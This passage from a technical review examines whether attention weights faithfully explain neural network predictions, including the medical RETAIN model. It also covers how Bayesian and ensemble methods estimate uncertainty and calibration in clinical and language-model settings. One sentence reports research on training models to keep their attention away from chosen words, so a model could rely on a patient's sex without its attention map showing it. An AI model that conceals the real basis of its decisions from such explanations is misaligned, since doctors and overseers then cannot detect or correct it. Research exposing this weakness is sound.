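maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

α is the model's own set of weights, α̃ is the alternative set and ŷ is the predicted probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets with no overlap. The search often found alternative weights with a JSD close to 0.69. For the film review, it found weights that favoured the word "was" instead of "waste" and still gave a probability of 0.01, so someone shown those weights would apparently have attributed the prediction to the wrong word.

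Diabetes was a partial exception. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction greatly, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace think a few indicative words determine these predictions. When the model predicted no diabetes, such alternative weights were easy to find, but this is weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it seems. If nothing in the notes points to diabetes, there is no reason to weight one word more than another, and the prediction should be the same however the weights are distributed.

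### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. But Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements.

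Replacement weights that keep the model's score the same are also easy to find. The average IMDB review has 179 words, and a yes-or-no model reduces them to one score. Keeping that score and making the weights add up to 1 imposes only two conditions on 179 weights, so other solutions are to be expected. Their existence does not show that the model ignored its own weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention might provide one explanation among several without being wrong.

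They proposed four tests, ran them on the classification tasks, and measured accuracy with the F1 score. F1 combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

Their simplest test was to train the LSTM with equal attention weights on all words. F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on the hockey and baseball posts, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They dropped both tasks, arguing that attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on the sports posts.

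Next, they retrained the LSTM from eight random starts to see how much attention weights vary by chance. For short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the weights stayed much the same. For notes on patients without diabetes, they varied a lot, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes look less extreme.

The third test used an LSTM's attention weights to weight the words in a second network, which processed each word separately, during both training and testing. If the LSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not have improved the second network's predictions.

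The last test was to train an adversary, a complete LSTM that learned to match the original model's predictions while moving its attention elsewhere. Training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α)

where TVD is the distance between the two models' predictions, KL is the divergence between their attention weights and λ sets how much the adversary gains by being different. The same adversary has to work for every text, which removes most of the freedom that Jain and Wallace had allowed.

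| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Guided network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Guided network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Guided network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
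| Guided network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

On all four tasks, the simpler network did better when guided by the LSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversary's weights, except on anaemia. On IMDB, the adversary's own F1 was 0.905, as good as the original's, yet its weights reduced the guided network's F1 to 0.700. The diabetes comparison is less fair, because that adversary's own F1 had already dropped to 0.690.

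These results are good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they faithfully explain the LSTM's predictions. The LSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights can encode its prediction, for instance by favouring positive words whenever it classifies a review as positive. The guided network would then do well whether or not those words caused the LSTM's prediction.

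With milder settings of λ, Wiegreffe and Pinter also found adversaries for all four tasks that kept the original F1 while their attention weights diverged from the original weights by 0.4 to 0.5. For most tasks, the adversary could shift its attention substantially before its predictions changed much. This supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though Jain and Wallace had exaggerated the effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation". They defend attention more firmly as a plausible explanation, but RETAIN's advantage over post-hoc methods is supposed to be its faithfulness.

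### Removing what the model attended to

Serrano and Smith (2019) set a lower standard in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asking only whether attention identifies the hidden states that matter most to the final layer, whatever words those states represent. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. The models sorted questions by topic or predicted a review's rating, choosing from five or ten possible answers.

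Some of the models attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. This is partly due to redundancy, which is not a fault in the weights. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, so the model can reach the same decision without one of them. Removing a random sentence changed the decision less often, so the weights did contain some information about importance.

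Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of importance until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared the ranking by attention with a ranking by gradient, meaning how fast the model's confidence changes with each attention weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the number of texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention ranking did. The test favors the gradient, which estimates almost exactly what the test measures. Even so, removing a smaller set of items than the attention ranking required would often have changed the decision.

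Models without any mixing changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent networks spread the evidence from a few words over many hidden states, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for their simple model.

### Large weights on evidence against the answer

Ordinary attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether a word supports the answer or counts against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They took the item with the largest weight, removed it and computed

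ΔC = confidence with the item − confidence without it

Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. If ΔC is negative, removing the item that supposedly explained the answer made the model more confident, which is called a violation.

| Violations, percent of cases | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 31 | 28 | 40 |
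| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

In one example, a review praised the service but called something else "horrible garbage". The model classified the review as negative, and the attention weights indicated that both the praise and the insult were reasons for that classification.

Liu and colleagues attribute the violations to the missing sign and to complicated models, since violations became more frequent as they added layers. The second row of the table suggests that violations also occur because attention tends to pick the wrong item. Multiplying the weight by only the size of the gradient halved the violations for Yelp and cut them by three quarters for news, even though the result is still never negative.

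### Training attention to be more faithful

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why changing the weights often has so little effect. Before the final probability, the model's score is a weighted average:

score = Σ αᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the score that the final layer would give to hidden state i alone. If every state has a score of 2, the average is 2 whatever the weights are. If one state has a score of 10 and the rest have 0, a weight of 0.2 on that state also gives 2, but moving the weight elsewhere gives 0. In ordinary LSTMs they found something close to the first case. Even neutral words had hidden states that gave nearly the same answer as the whole sentence.

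Their remedy was to keep each hidden state hₜ close to the embedding eₜ of its own word by adding a penalty to the training objective:

(δ / T) Σ ‖hₜ − eₜ‖²

where T is the number of words and δ is the strength of the penalty. On IMDB, shuffling the weights after training then lowered F1 by 43 points, compared with 13 points without the penalty. F1 with the proper weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. For anaemia, the loss from shuffling rose from 22 points to 28. This makes the weights matter more, which a faithful explanation requires, but it doesn't prove that the words with large weights are the real reasons. Information from other words can still reach a hidden state.

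Their results with ordinary LSTMs also cast doubt on Wiegreffe and Pinter's decision to drop the hockey and baseball posts. Replacing the trained weights with equal ones lowered the score on these posts by 10 to 35 points, depending on the type of attention, although a model trained with equal weights from the start loses less than one point. An explanation has to describe the model, and a model trained with attention may rely on it even if the task doesn't require it.

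Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, multiplied each hidden state by both its attention weight and a score that depends only on the word, not its context. They tried three ways to compute the score. One, inspired by RETAIN, learns a separate weight for each dimension of the word's embedding. They then deleted words in order of importance until the prediction changed.

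Ranking by attention weight alone improved only a little. With one type of attention, the average share of words that had to be deleted fell from 44 percent to between 39 and 43 percent, depending on how the score was computed. Multiplying each weight by its gradient worked much better, reducing the share from 32 percent to between 17 and 24 percent. For hospital notes, this meant deleting about 44 words instead of 220. A likely reason is that the gradient reflects the new word score, while the attention weight leaves it out. Readers then can't get the better explanation directly from the attention weights.

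Training can also make attention less faithful. Tutek and Šnajder cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep their attention away from chosen words without losing much accuracy. A model trained this way could, for example, rely on a patient's sex without its attention map showing it.

### Tests from 2026

Researchers are still running versions of these experiments on newer models. *CVTA* (2026), on forecasting irregular time series, follows Serrano and Smith's method and compares the effects of masking the three most and three least attended variables. Masking the least attended had almost no effect on the error, and *CVTA* cites this as part of its evidence that the weights are faithful. But zeroing a weight that is already near zero will hardly change a weighted average, whatever the variable does elsewhere in the model. A stronger test would remove the variable from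 the input.

The result of a deletion test also depends on how the input is removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared explanation methods for breast MRI scans by deleting the regions that each method marked as important and measuring how the model's confidence changed. The same two methods ranked highest each time, but their order depended on what replaced the deleted regions. A model may react to an odd-looking replacement as well as to the loss of information, so a single deletion test can rank the methods wrongly. Liu and colleagues had averaged over three ways of removing items for this reason.

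*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that was told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most inclined to use the word, attention to it averaged 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when the model avoided it. Attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. The average weights therefore did not show why the model obeyed in some cases and not others. Because they were averaged over many attention units, a difference in a few units could have gone unnoticed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* treats attention as a signal of where information can flow, not of what the model does with it.

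### What carries over to RETAIN

The dispute has affected how researchers regard attention in medicine. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) cites Jain and Wallace as a reason to doubt that attention weights measure importance. The review *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* describes RETAIN-style attention as designed for interpretability but says the reliability of attention weights is debated.

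RETAIN avoids the main problem in these experiments, the mixing of information between inputs, because each of its weights applies to the embedding of a single visit. The simple models in which attention weights explained predictions well also avoided this mixing. But those models computed the weights from each word separately, whereas RETAIN computes its weights with recurrent networks that combine information across visits, so other visits affect the size of each weight.

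Shuffling RETAIN's visit weights would probably change its predictions more than shuffling attention weights did for many of the LSTMs. In the earlier worked example, the two visits had values of 0.25 and 1.9 before weighting, and their weights were 0.2 and 0.8. Swapping the weights reduces the sum from 1.57 to 0.58 and the risk from 64 to 40 percent. The swap has this effect because the visits' values differ, and it would have changed nothing if both had been 1.9.

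The correlation with gradients would say nothing about RETAIN's contribution scores. Jain and Wallace computed gradients with attention held fixed, and for a code in the record that gradient is

∂s/∂xⱼₖ = αⱼ W·(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)

which is the contribution itself. The agreement would be perfect by construction. Deletion is a real test, because the networks then recompute their weights. In the worked example, deleting code A lowered the score by 1.18 although its contribution was 1.44.

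Finding other values of α and β that give the same risk would also be a weak objection. Each visit has 129 weights and there is only one score, so many alternatives must exist, but RETAIN did not use them for that patient. It would be more informative to train a second RETAIN adversarially, to match the first model's predictions with very different contributions. If this succeeded, each model's contributions would still accurately describe its own calculation, but a doctor could not treat either set as the explanation that the data support.

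RETAIN should also do better than ordinary attention on the violation test, because its contributions can be negative. The sign of a contribution can still be a wrong guide to what happens when someone deletes the code. If a diagnosis contributes 0.1 and deleting it raises the other contributions by 0.3 in total, the score rises by 0.2, although the diagnosis appeared to raise the risk. This is less likely for the largest contribution, which is the one the test examines. A doctor who looked only at the visit weights α couldn't tell whether a visit raised or lowered the risk.

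### Direct tests of RETAIN

In *What went wrong and when?*, Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020) included RETAIN in a test on simulated data, where they knew which measurements determined the outcome. In the easiest dataset, three measurements varied over time and the outcome changed as soon as one particular measurement spiked. In the other two datasets, hidden states determined which measurement mattered. The table gives the AUC of each explanation, which here is the chance that it ranks a truly important measurement above an unimportant one.

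| Explanation | Spikes | Hidden states | Hidden states, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT, the researchers' own method | 0.968 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.482 | 0.529 |
| RETAIN | 0.249 | 0.510 | 0.521 |

RETAIN did far worse than guessing on the spike data, though its result had a large standard deviation of 0.168. On the other two datasets it was close to guessing, but so were most of the post-hoc methods. Replacing the measurements that RETAIN ranked highest in the spike data with earlier values lowered the black box's AUC by only 0.001, while replacing those that FIT ranked highest lowered it by 0.323.

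This is the most direct evidence against RETAIN's explanations, but it does not settle whether they are faithful. The post-hoc methods explained a recurrent network that predicted the spike outcome almost perfectly (AUC 0.99), whereas RETAIN's weights describe its own calculation. If RETAIN had learned the task badly, or in a different way, its explanations could have been faithful without pointing to the spike. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge that such tests depend on how reliable the model is. A more worrying possibility is that the spike drove RETAIN's prediction by changing the weights of other measurements, so that the explanation attributed the prediction to them instead.

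Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, compared 14 explanation methods, including RETAIN, on predicting circulatory failure in intensive care. The data had 231 features, recorded every five minutes for up to a week. Integrated gradients and similar methods gave a separate map for each prediction, and these maps differed significantly between predictions only five minutes apart, even though the patient was already in circulatory failure. RETAIN gave one map for the whole stay, so it could not have this problem, but Yadav and Subbian warn that relying on attention can also make explanations inconsistent. They looked at maps for only two patients and judged them by eye, which tested whether the explanations seemed sensible but not whether they were faithful.

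The best test for RETAIN would be to delete codes from many real records and compare the changes in the score with the codes' contributions, but nobody seems to have published one. Deleting codes is easier than deleting parts of an MRI scan, because changing a 1 to a 0 produces the record of a patient who never had that code. Some of those records would still be unrealistic. For example, if valve disease is deleted but the valve operation is left in, the model has to score a patient unlike any it saw in training. Researchers would therefore need to delete closely related codes together as well as one at a time.

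## Tests of Bayesian uncertainty estimates

Researchers can test a contribution score by deleting the medical code it belongs to and rerunning the model, but they cannot test a predicted risk of 25 percent this way, because they observe only whether the patient develops heart failure, not the risk itself. They can only check predictions for groups of patients, or check whether the model is wrong more often when its estimated uncertainty is higher.

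### How researchers grade uncertainty

A model is calibrated if a quarter of the patients with a predicted risk of 25 percent fall ill, and likewise for every other risk. To test this, researchers sort patients into bins by predicted risk and plot the share who fell ill in each bin against the average prediction. The plot is a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on its diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of patients in each bin:

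ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share who fell ill in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

where bin b holds n_b of the N patients. Here is an example with 1,000 patients.

| Average predicted risk | Patients | Fell ill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 60 (10%) | 0 |
| 40% | 300 | 90 (30%) | 10 points |
| 80% | 100 | 50 (50%) | 30 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 6 percentage points. When a model chooses between several answers, researchers usually compare its confidence in the chosen answer with how often that answer is right.

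A low ECE does not make a model useful. In the 2016 heart-failure study, a program that gave everyone the average risk of 12 percent would have had an ECE near zero but would have ranked patients no better than guessing. Mistakes can also cancel within a bin. If half the patients in the first row had a true risk of zero and the other half had a true risk of 20 percent, the gap would still be zero. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. A model cannot get the best possible Brier score by giving everyone the same risk.

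Another kind of test lets the model decline to answer the cases it is most uncertain about. Suppose a model makes 10 mistakes in 100 cases and passes the 20 most uncertain cases to a doctor. If those 20 include six of the mistakes, the model is right in 76 of the remaining 80 cases, or 95 percent. Passing on 20 random cases would leave its accuracy at about 90 percent, so the uncertainty estimate helps to find mistakes. This tests only how the model ranks its cases by uncertainty, so doubling every uncertainty would not change the result.

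Temperature scaling can also improve calibration, and it takes less computation than Bayesian methods. After training, the designer divides every score by one constant, chosen to make the probabilities fit a held-out set of patients. For example, a score of 3 means a risk of 95 percent, and dividing it by 2 lowers the risk to 82 percent. This doesn't change the ranking of the patients, so the AUC stays the same. If a Bayesian method only improves calibration on familiar data, it should be compared with temperature scaling to see whether the extra computation is justified.

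### Data that differ from the training set

Calibration matters most when a hospital uses a model on patients unlike those in the training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration on unfamiliar data by training networks on ordinary data and changing the test data by increasing amounts. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. For a model that predicts clicks on adverts, they replaced categories in the input with random new ones. The table gives the median ECE over the changed versions of each dataset, in percentage points.

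| Method | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (ImageNet) | Advert clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 10.2 | 9.7 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| Variational inference | 6.4 | – | 25.4 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.0 |

Every method became less reliable as the data moved further from the training set, and good calibration on familiar data usually did not carry over to unfamiliar data. Temperature scaling did well on mild distortions of the small photographs, but in the worst quarter of cases its ECE was at least 18 points, compared with 11 for the ensemble. Ensembles did best on most measures. Their larger size does not explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of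 an ensemble of ten.

The advert data are the most similar to medical records, since 26 of their 39 inputs are categories and a hospital's data change in much the same way when it adopts new codes. On the advert data, the ensemble had a better AUC and Brier score than the ordinary network but no better ECE, and temperature scaling made calibration worse. The case for ensembles is therefore weaker for a model like RETAIN than the results on photographs suggest.

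Methods that treated only the last layer as uncertain helped little, and they often did worse than the ordinary network on distorted photographs and on text from unfamiliar sources. Adding uncertainty to RETAIN through its 129 output parameters alone may have the same weakness.

None of the methods reliably detected completely unfamiliar data. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on DNA from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. When the best method was at least 90 percent confident, it was right less than 65 percent of the time. The ranking of methods also depended on the task. Variational inference performed best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers found it hard to get it to work on larger datasets.

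### A sharpened posterior that predicted better

One might blame these failures on poor approximations to the posterior. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found evidence that the posterior itself was at fault. They raised it to a power,

p_T(w|D) ∝ p(w|D)^(1/T)

where T is again called a temperature, though here it applies to the distribution over weights and not to a model's score. The ordinary posterior has T = 1. A lower T sharpens it, as if the training data contained each patient 1/T times.

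The earlier model with a single weight learned from three patients and predicted a risk of 82 percent. Setting T = 1/2 counts each patient twice. This raises the posterior probability of the larger weight from 85 to 97 percent and the predicted risk to 87 percent, close to the 88 percent that ordinary training would give.

By Bayesian reasoning, it is a mistake to count the hospital's three patients as six. But Wenzel and colleagues found that predictions on small photographs improved greatly when T was below 1/10. At T = 1, they were worse than those of a single network with ordinary training. On IMDB film reviews, the best T was between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had sharpened their posteriors, sometimes by accident.

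They then looked for the cause. Their sampling method seemed accurate, because it agreed with a more exact method on small networks. Changing the number of training examples in each step did not remove the effect. The prior looked more suspicious. Before any training, each network drawn from the usual bell-shaped prior favoured the same few classes whatever the photograph showed. No designer would choose that assumption deliberately, which further weakens the claim that a prior makes a network transparent. However, making the prior wider or narrower did not solve the problem.

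### What near-exact posteriors showed

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) removed most of the doubt about approximation by using an enormous amount of computing power. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the posterior and records its positions. Given enough time, these positions are samples from the true posterior. For small photographs, the researchers ran this method on 512 specialised chips and collected 720 networks. This took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes over the training data, or 300,000 ordinary training runs of 200 passes each.

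With T = 1, these networks together predicted more accurately than an ensemble of 50 and had a better likelihood, with similar calibration. So a carefully computed posterior can work well without sharpening. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code from the 2020 study and traced the effect on photographs mainly to data augmentation, which adds flipped and cropped copies of each training image. Augmentation gives the network more evidence than the formula for the posterior counts, so a lower T may partly correct for the difference.

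Data augmentation does not explain the result on film reviews, because the 2020 study did not augment them. Izmailov and colleagues found that T = 1 gave the best accuracy on the reviews too, but they used a much narrower prior and a more exact sampling method, and either might account for the difference. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) found that each of the three factors in its title could produce the effect alone. Curation matters because dataset builders may keep only images with a clear label, and a label on which several people agree is stronger evidence than one person's guess.

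*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more general answer in a chapter based on work by Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa. They proved that sharpening helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits even the training data less well than it could. A wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if it causes underfitting. On this view, adjusting T is a reasonable fix, but a designer who chooses T by how well the model predicts can no longer say that the spread of the predictions follows from the data and a stated prior.

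On distorted photographs, the near-exact posterior was less accurate than every method in the comparison that used less compute. Under strong distortion, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. Researchers often recommend Bayesian networks for handling such changes in the data. The result also suggests that ensembles did well in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues for some reason other than approximating the posterior, since a much closer approximation did badly here.

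Ensembles resemble the near-exact posterior more than standard variational inference does. This supports the view of Wilson and Izmailov, who also worked on the 2021 study, that ensembles are a rough Bayesian average. For some photographs, some sampled networks gave the right answer a probability near 1 and others gave it a probability near 0. Each was overconfident, but their average could still be well calibrated. Predictions from real networks can therefore differ as widely as those for Patient B, whose 50 percent was an average of 5 and 95.

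### Fine-tuning language models

Sampling a posterior over billions of weights is infeasible, so recent work on language models models uncertainty in only a small part of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and thin matrices of width 9, LoRA learns 73,728 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make a model overconfident, even if it was fairly well calibrated before.

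Among the Bayesian versions, Laplace LoRA fits a bell curve around the finished correction, while BLoB learns a mean and a spread during fine-tuning (*Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026). *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the uncertainty into small 9-by-9 matrices and expands random draws of these into A and B. Each draw produces a slightly different language model, and the final answer averages over four of them.

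They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on six sets of reasoning questions. In a second test, they fine-tuned it on one set of elementary science questions, then asked it about computer science, engineering, law and health. The table gives the average ECE, in percentage points, across the six sets and across the four unfamiliar subjects.

| Method | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar subjects |
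|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 18.0 | 35.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4 | 18.2 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 5.4 | 34.3 |
| Laplace, all of the correction | 4.8 | 17.2 |
| BLoB | 5.1 | 19.2 |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 5.0 | 15.2 |

Lin and colleagues report that their method reduces ECE by up to 84 percent. The 84 percent reduction was on one dataset, where ECE fell from 30.8 points with ordinary LoRA to 4.9. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reached 12.8 on that dataset and achieved most of the improvement across all six. On unfamiliar subjects, it did about as well as two of the Bayesian methods, which is better than the 2019 results suggested. The last-layer method again failed when the data changed.

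The Bayesian methods look better on harder problems. When the same researchers fine-tuned a model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics, temperature scaling left the ECE almost unchanged at 8.9 points, while Bayesian-LoRA reduced it to 6.3 without losing accuracy. Training took about 1.2 times as long as with ordinary LoRA, and answering with four samples took 2.8 times as long.

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, supports a similar conclusion. Collecting a validation set and applying temperature scaling is probably a simpler way to get a well-calibrated classifier. Bayesian fine-tuning helps most when there are few training examples and the original model contains little information about the subject. It also gives greater uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, which could help people choose what data to collect next. In the benchmark, Laplace LoRA was inconsistent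 and used a lot of memory, but it did well in the tests by Lin and colleagues, so the ranking of the Bayesian methods is still unsettled.

The uncertainty covers only the correction, so if the original model learned something false from its training text, every sampled version may repeat it with full confidence.

### Referring doubtful eye scans to a doctor

In medicine, a model that can decline to answer can leave uncertain cases to a doctor. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained networks to find diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the eye. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and set aside the most uncertain photographs for a doctor to examine. The main test set had 53,576 photographs, and a second had 1,200 from a different source,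 which they did not use for training. The table gives the AUC on the remaining photographs.

| Task and test set | All scans | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy, main set | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Moderate or worse, main set | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
| Any retinopathy, second set | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Moderate or worse, second set | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

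The gains are steady on both sets. In the main test for any retinopathy, referring the most uncertain 20 percent of scans raised accuracy on the rest to at least 90 percent, while referring a random 20 percent left it at about 87. That is roughly 1,300 fewer mistakes over the remaining 43,000 or so scans. The British health service's minimum standard is to find 85 percent of patients with the disease and clear 80 percent of those without it. Leibig and colleagues had to refer between none and 20 percent of scans to exceed that standard, depending on the network and the task.

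Leibig and colleagues also tried referring the scans for which an ordinary network gave a probability near 50 percent, but this did not improve performance consistently. The referral test is better evidence for Bayesian uncertainty than a low ECE, because a hospital could act on the result directly. But it did not measure how well doctors handle the referred scans, which may be hard for them too. Referring 20 percent of the main set would mean about 10,700 extra scans to examine.

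The choice of approximation can also affect accuracy. *Uncertainty-aware diabetic retinopathy detection using deep learning enhanced by Bayesian approaches* applies two approximations to the same kind of network and reports, on another collection of eye photographs, 97.68 percent accuracy with Monte Carlo dropout and 94.23 percent with variational inference.

### Two hundred models and one patient

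In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records* (2019), Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues trained 200 recurrent networks to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Edward Choi, the first author of the RETAIN paper, was one of the researchers.

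The 200 models performed almost equally well by the usual measures, with an average AUC of 0.862 (standard deviation 0.003) and an average ECE under 2 percentage points. Yet for some patients, the lowest and highest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. This range exaggerates the typical disagreement because it depends only on the two most extreme models. But a hospital that trained only one model could have ended up with either of those two, and its test results would not have shown how much the predictions could differ.

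The disagreement also affected decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own cut-off, set to catch 70 percent of deaths. Nearly all the networks made the same decision for some patients, but they were divided on others. Networks that predicted better for men also tended to predict worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44 across the 200 networks. Chance variation in training could therefore harm one group of patients without changing the overall score.

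These results show why calibration reveals little about a single patient's risk. All 200 networks were well calibrated, so each could pass the standard test, yet they gave the same patient very different risks. No outcome could show which network was right about that patient. Training on more patients of the same kind should bring the predictions closer together, which would directly test whether their spread measures a lack of data.

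Training 200 networks takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried single networks in which only some of the weights had a distribution. Making the embeddings uncertain worked best on this dataset. The AUC was 0.861, compared with 0.864 for the average of the 200 networks, and the spread of predictions looked similar for the four patients they plotted. The network had 7.2 million parameters, compared with 6.2 million for each member of the ensemble. Making only the output layer uncertain worked worse. On a second dataset, from intensive-care units across the United States, a network with distributions over all its weights did better, so researchers probably have to choose which weights to make uncertain separately for each hospital's data.

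Embeddings with uncertainty estimates also show which inputs the network has learned least about. In doctors' notes, the most certain words were common ones such as "the" and "and", and the least certain were rare ones such as "parvus". Certainty did not follow frequency exactly, since "tracing" was among the most certain words but appeared about a quarter less often than the others in that group. The same idea would suit RETAIN, whose contribution formula uses each diagnosis's embedding directly.

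### RETAIN with uncertain attention

Heo, Lee and colleagues joined the two approaches in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention for Reliable Interpretation and Prediction*, published in 2018. They kept RETAIN's structure but made its attention random. For each number that softmax or tanh will turn into an attention weight, the recurrent networks now compute a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model draws the number from a bell curve:

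z = μ(x, ω) + σ(x, ω) × ε

Here x is the patient's record, ω is the weights of the recurrent networks, and ε is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Therefore z is normally distributed, but the attention weight itself is not.

Suppose one position of β has a mean of 0.5 before tanh. If σ is 0.1, β lies between 0.29 and 0.60 within two standard deviations, and the input moves the score in a consistent direction. If σ is 1, β lies between −0.91 and 0.99, so even the direction is unclear. Because σ depends on the record, β for the same measurement can have a narrow spread for one patient and a wide one for another.

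The model also has a second source of randomness. Monte Carlo dropout in the recurrent networks represents epistemic uncertainty, while σ represents noise in the individual record. In principle, training maximises

E[log p(y | x, z, ω)] − KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω)) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where q is the approximate posterior and p the prior. With dropout, the first penalty becomes ordinary weight decay. Heo and colleagues made the second one zero by using the same distribution for q(z) and p(z). What remains is simple to compute:

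Σₙ log p(yₙ | z̃ₙ, xₙ) − λ‖M‖²

where z̃ₙ is a random draw for patient n, M contains the weights before dropout, and λ sets the strength of the decay. To make a prediction, the model repeats the draws and averages the resulting risks.

With a fixed prior on z, the dropped second penalty would have stopped σ from shrinking towards zero. Without it, σ stays large mainly where random changes in the attention do little harm to the predictions. A large σ may therefore reflect how little the exact weight matters rather than the model's uncertainty about whether the measurement is relevant.

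### Results on six tasks

The researchers compared their model with plain RETAIN on three sets of records. The first had 4,000 intensive-care stays, with 36 measurements over 48 hours, and provided four tasks. The second had 3,699 people with up to eleven years of medical check-ups, of whom 1,233 developed pancreatic cancer. They used the third, which had 22,395 intensive-care stays, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The table gives ECE in percentage points.

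| Task | AUC, plain RETAIN | AUC, uncertain attention | ECE, plain RETAIN | ECE, uncertain attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.7652 | 0.7827 | 7.23 | 4.22 |
| Stay under three days | 0.8515 | 0.8628 | 2.04 | 1.43 |
| Heart condition | 0.9485 | 0.9563 | 5.70 | 3.33 |
| Recovery from surgery | 0.8830 | 0.9049 | 4.89 | 4.46 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.8528 | 0.8604 | 5.45 | 3.61 |
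| Sepsis | 0.7965 | 0.8017 | 3.05 | 1.78 |

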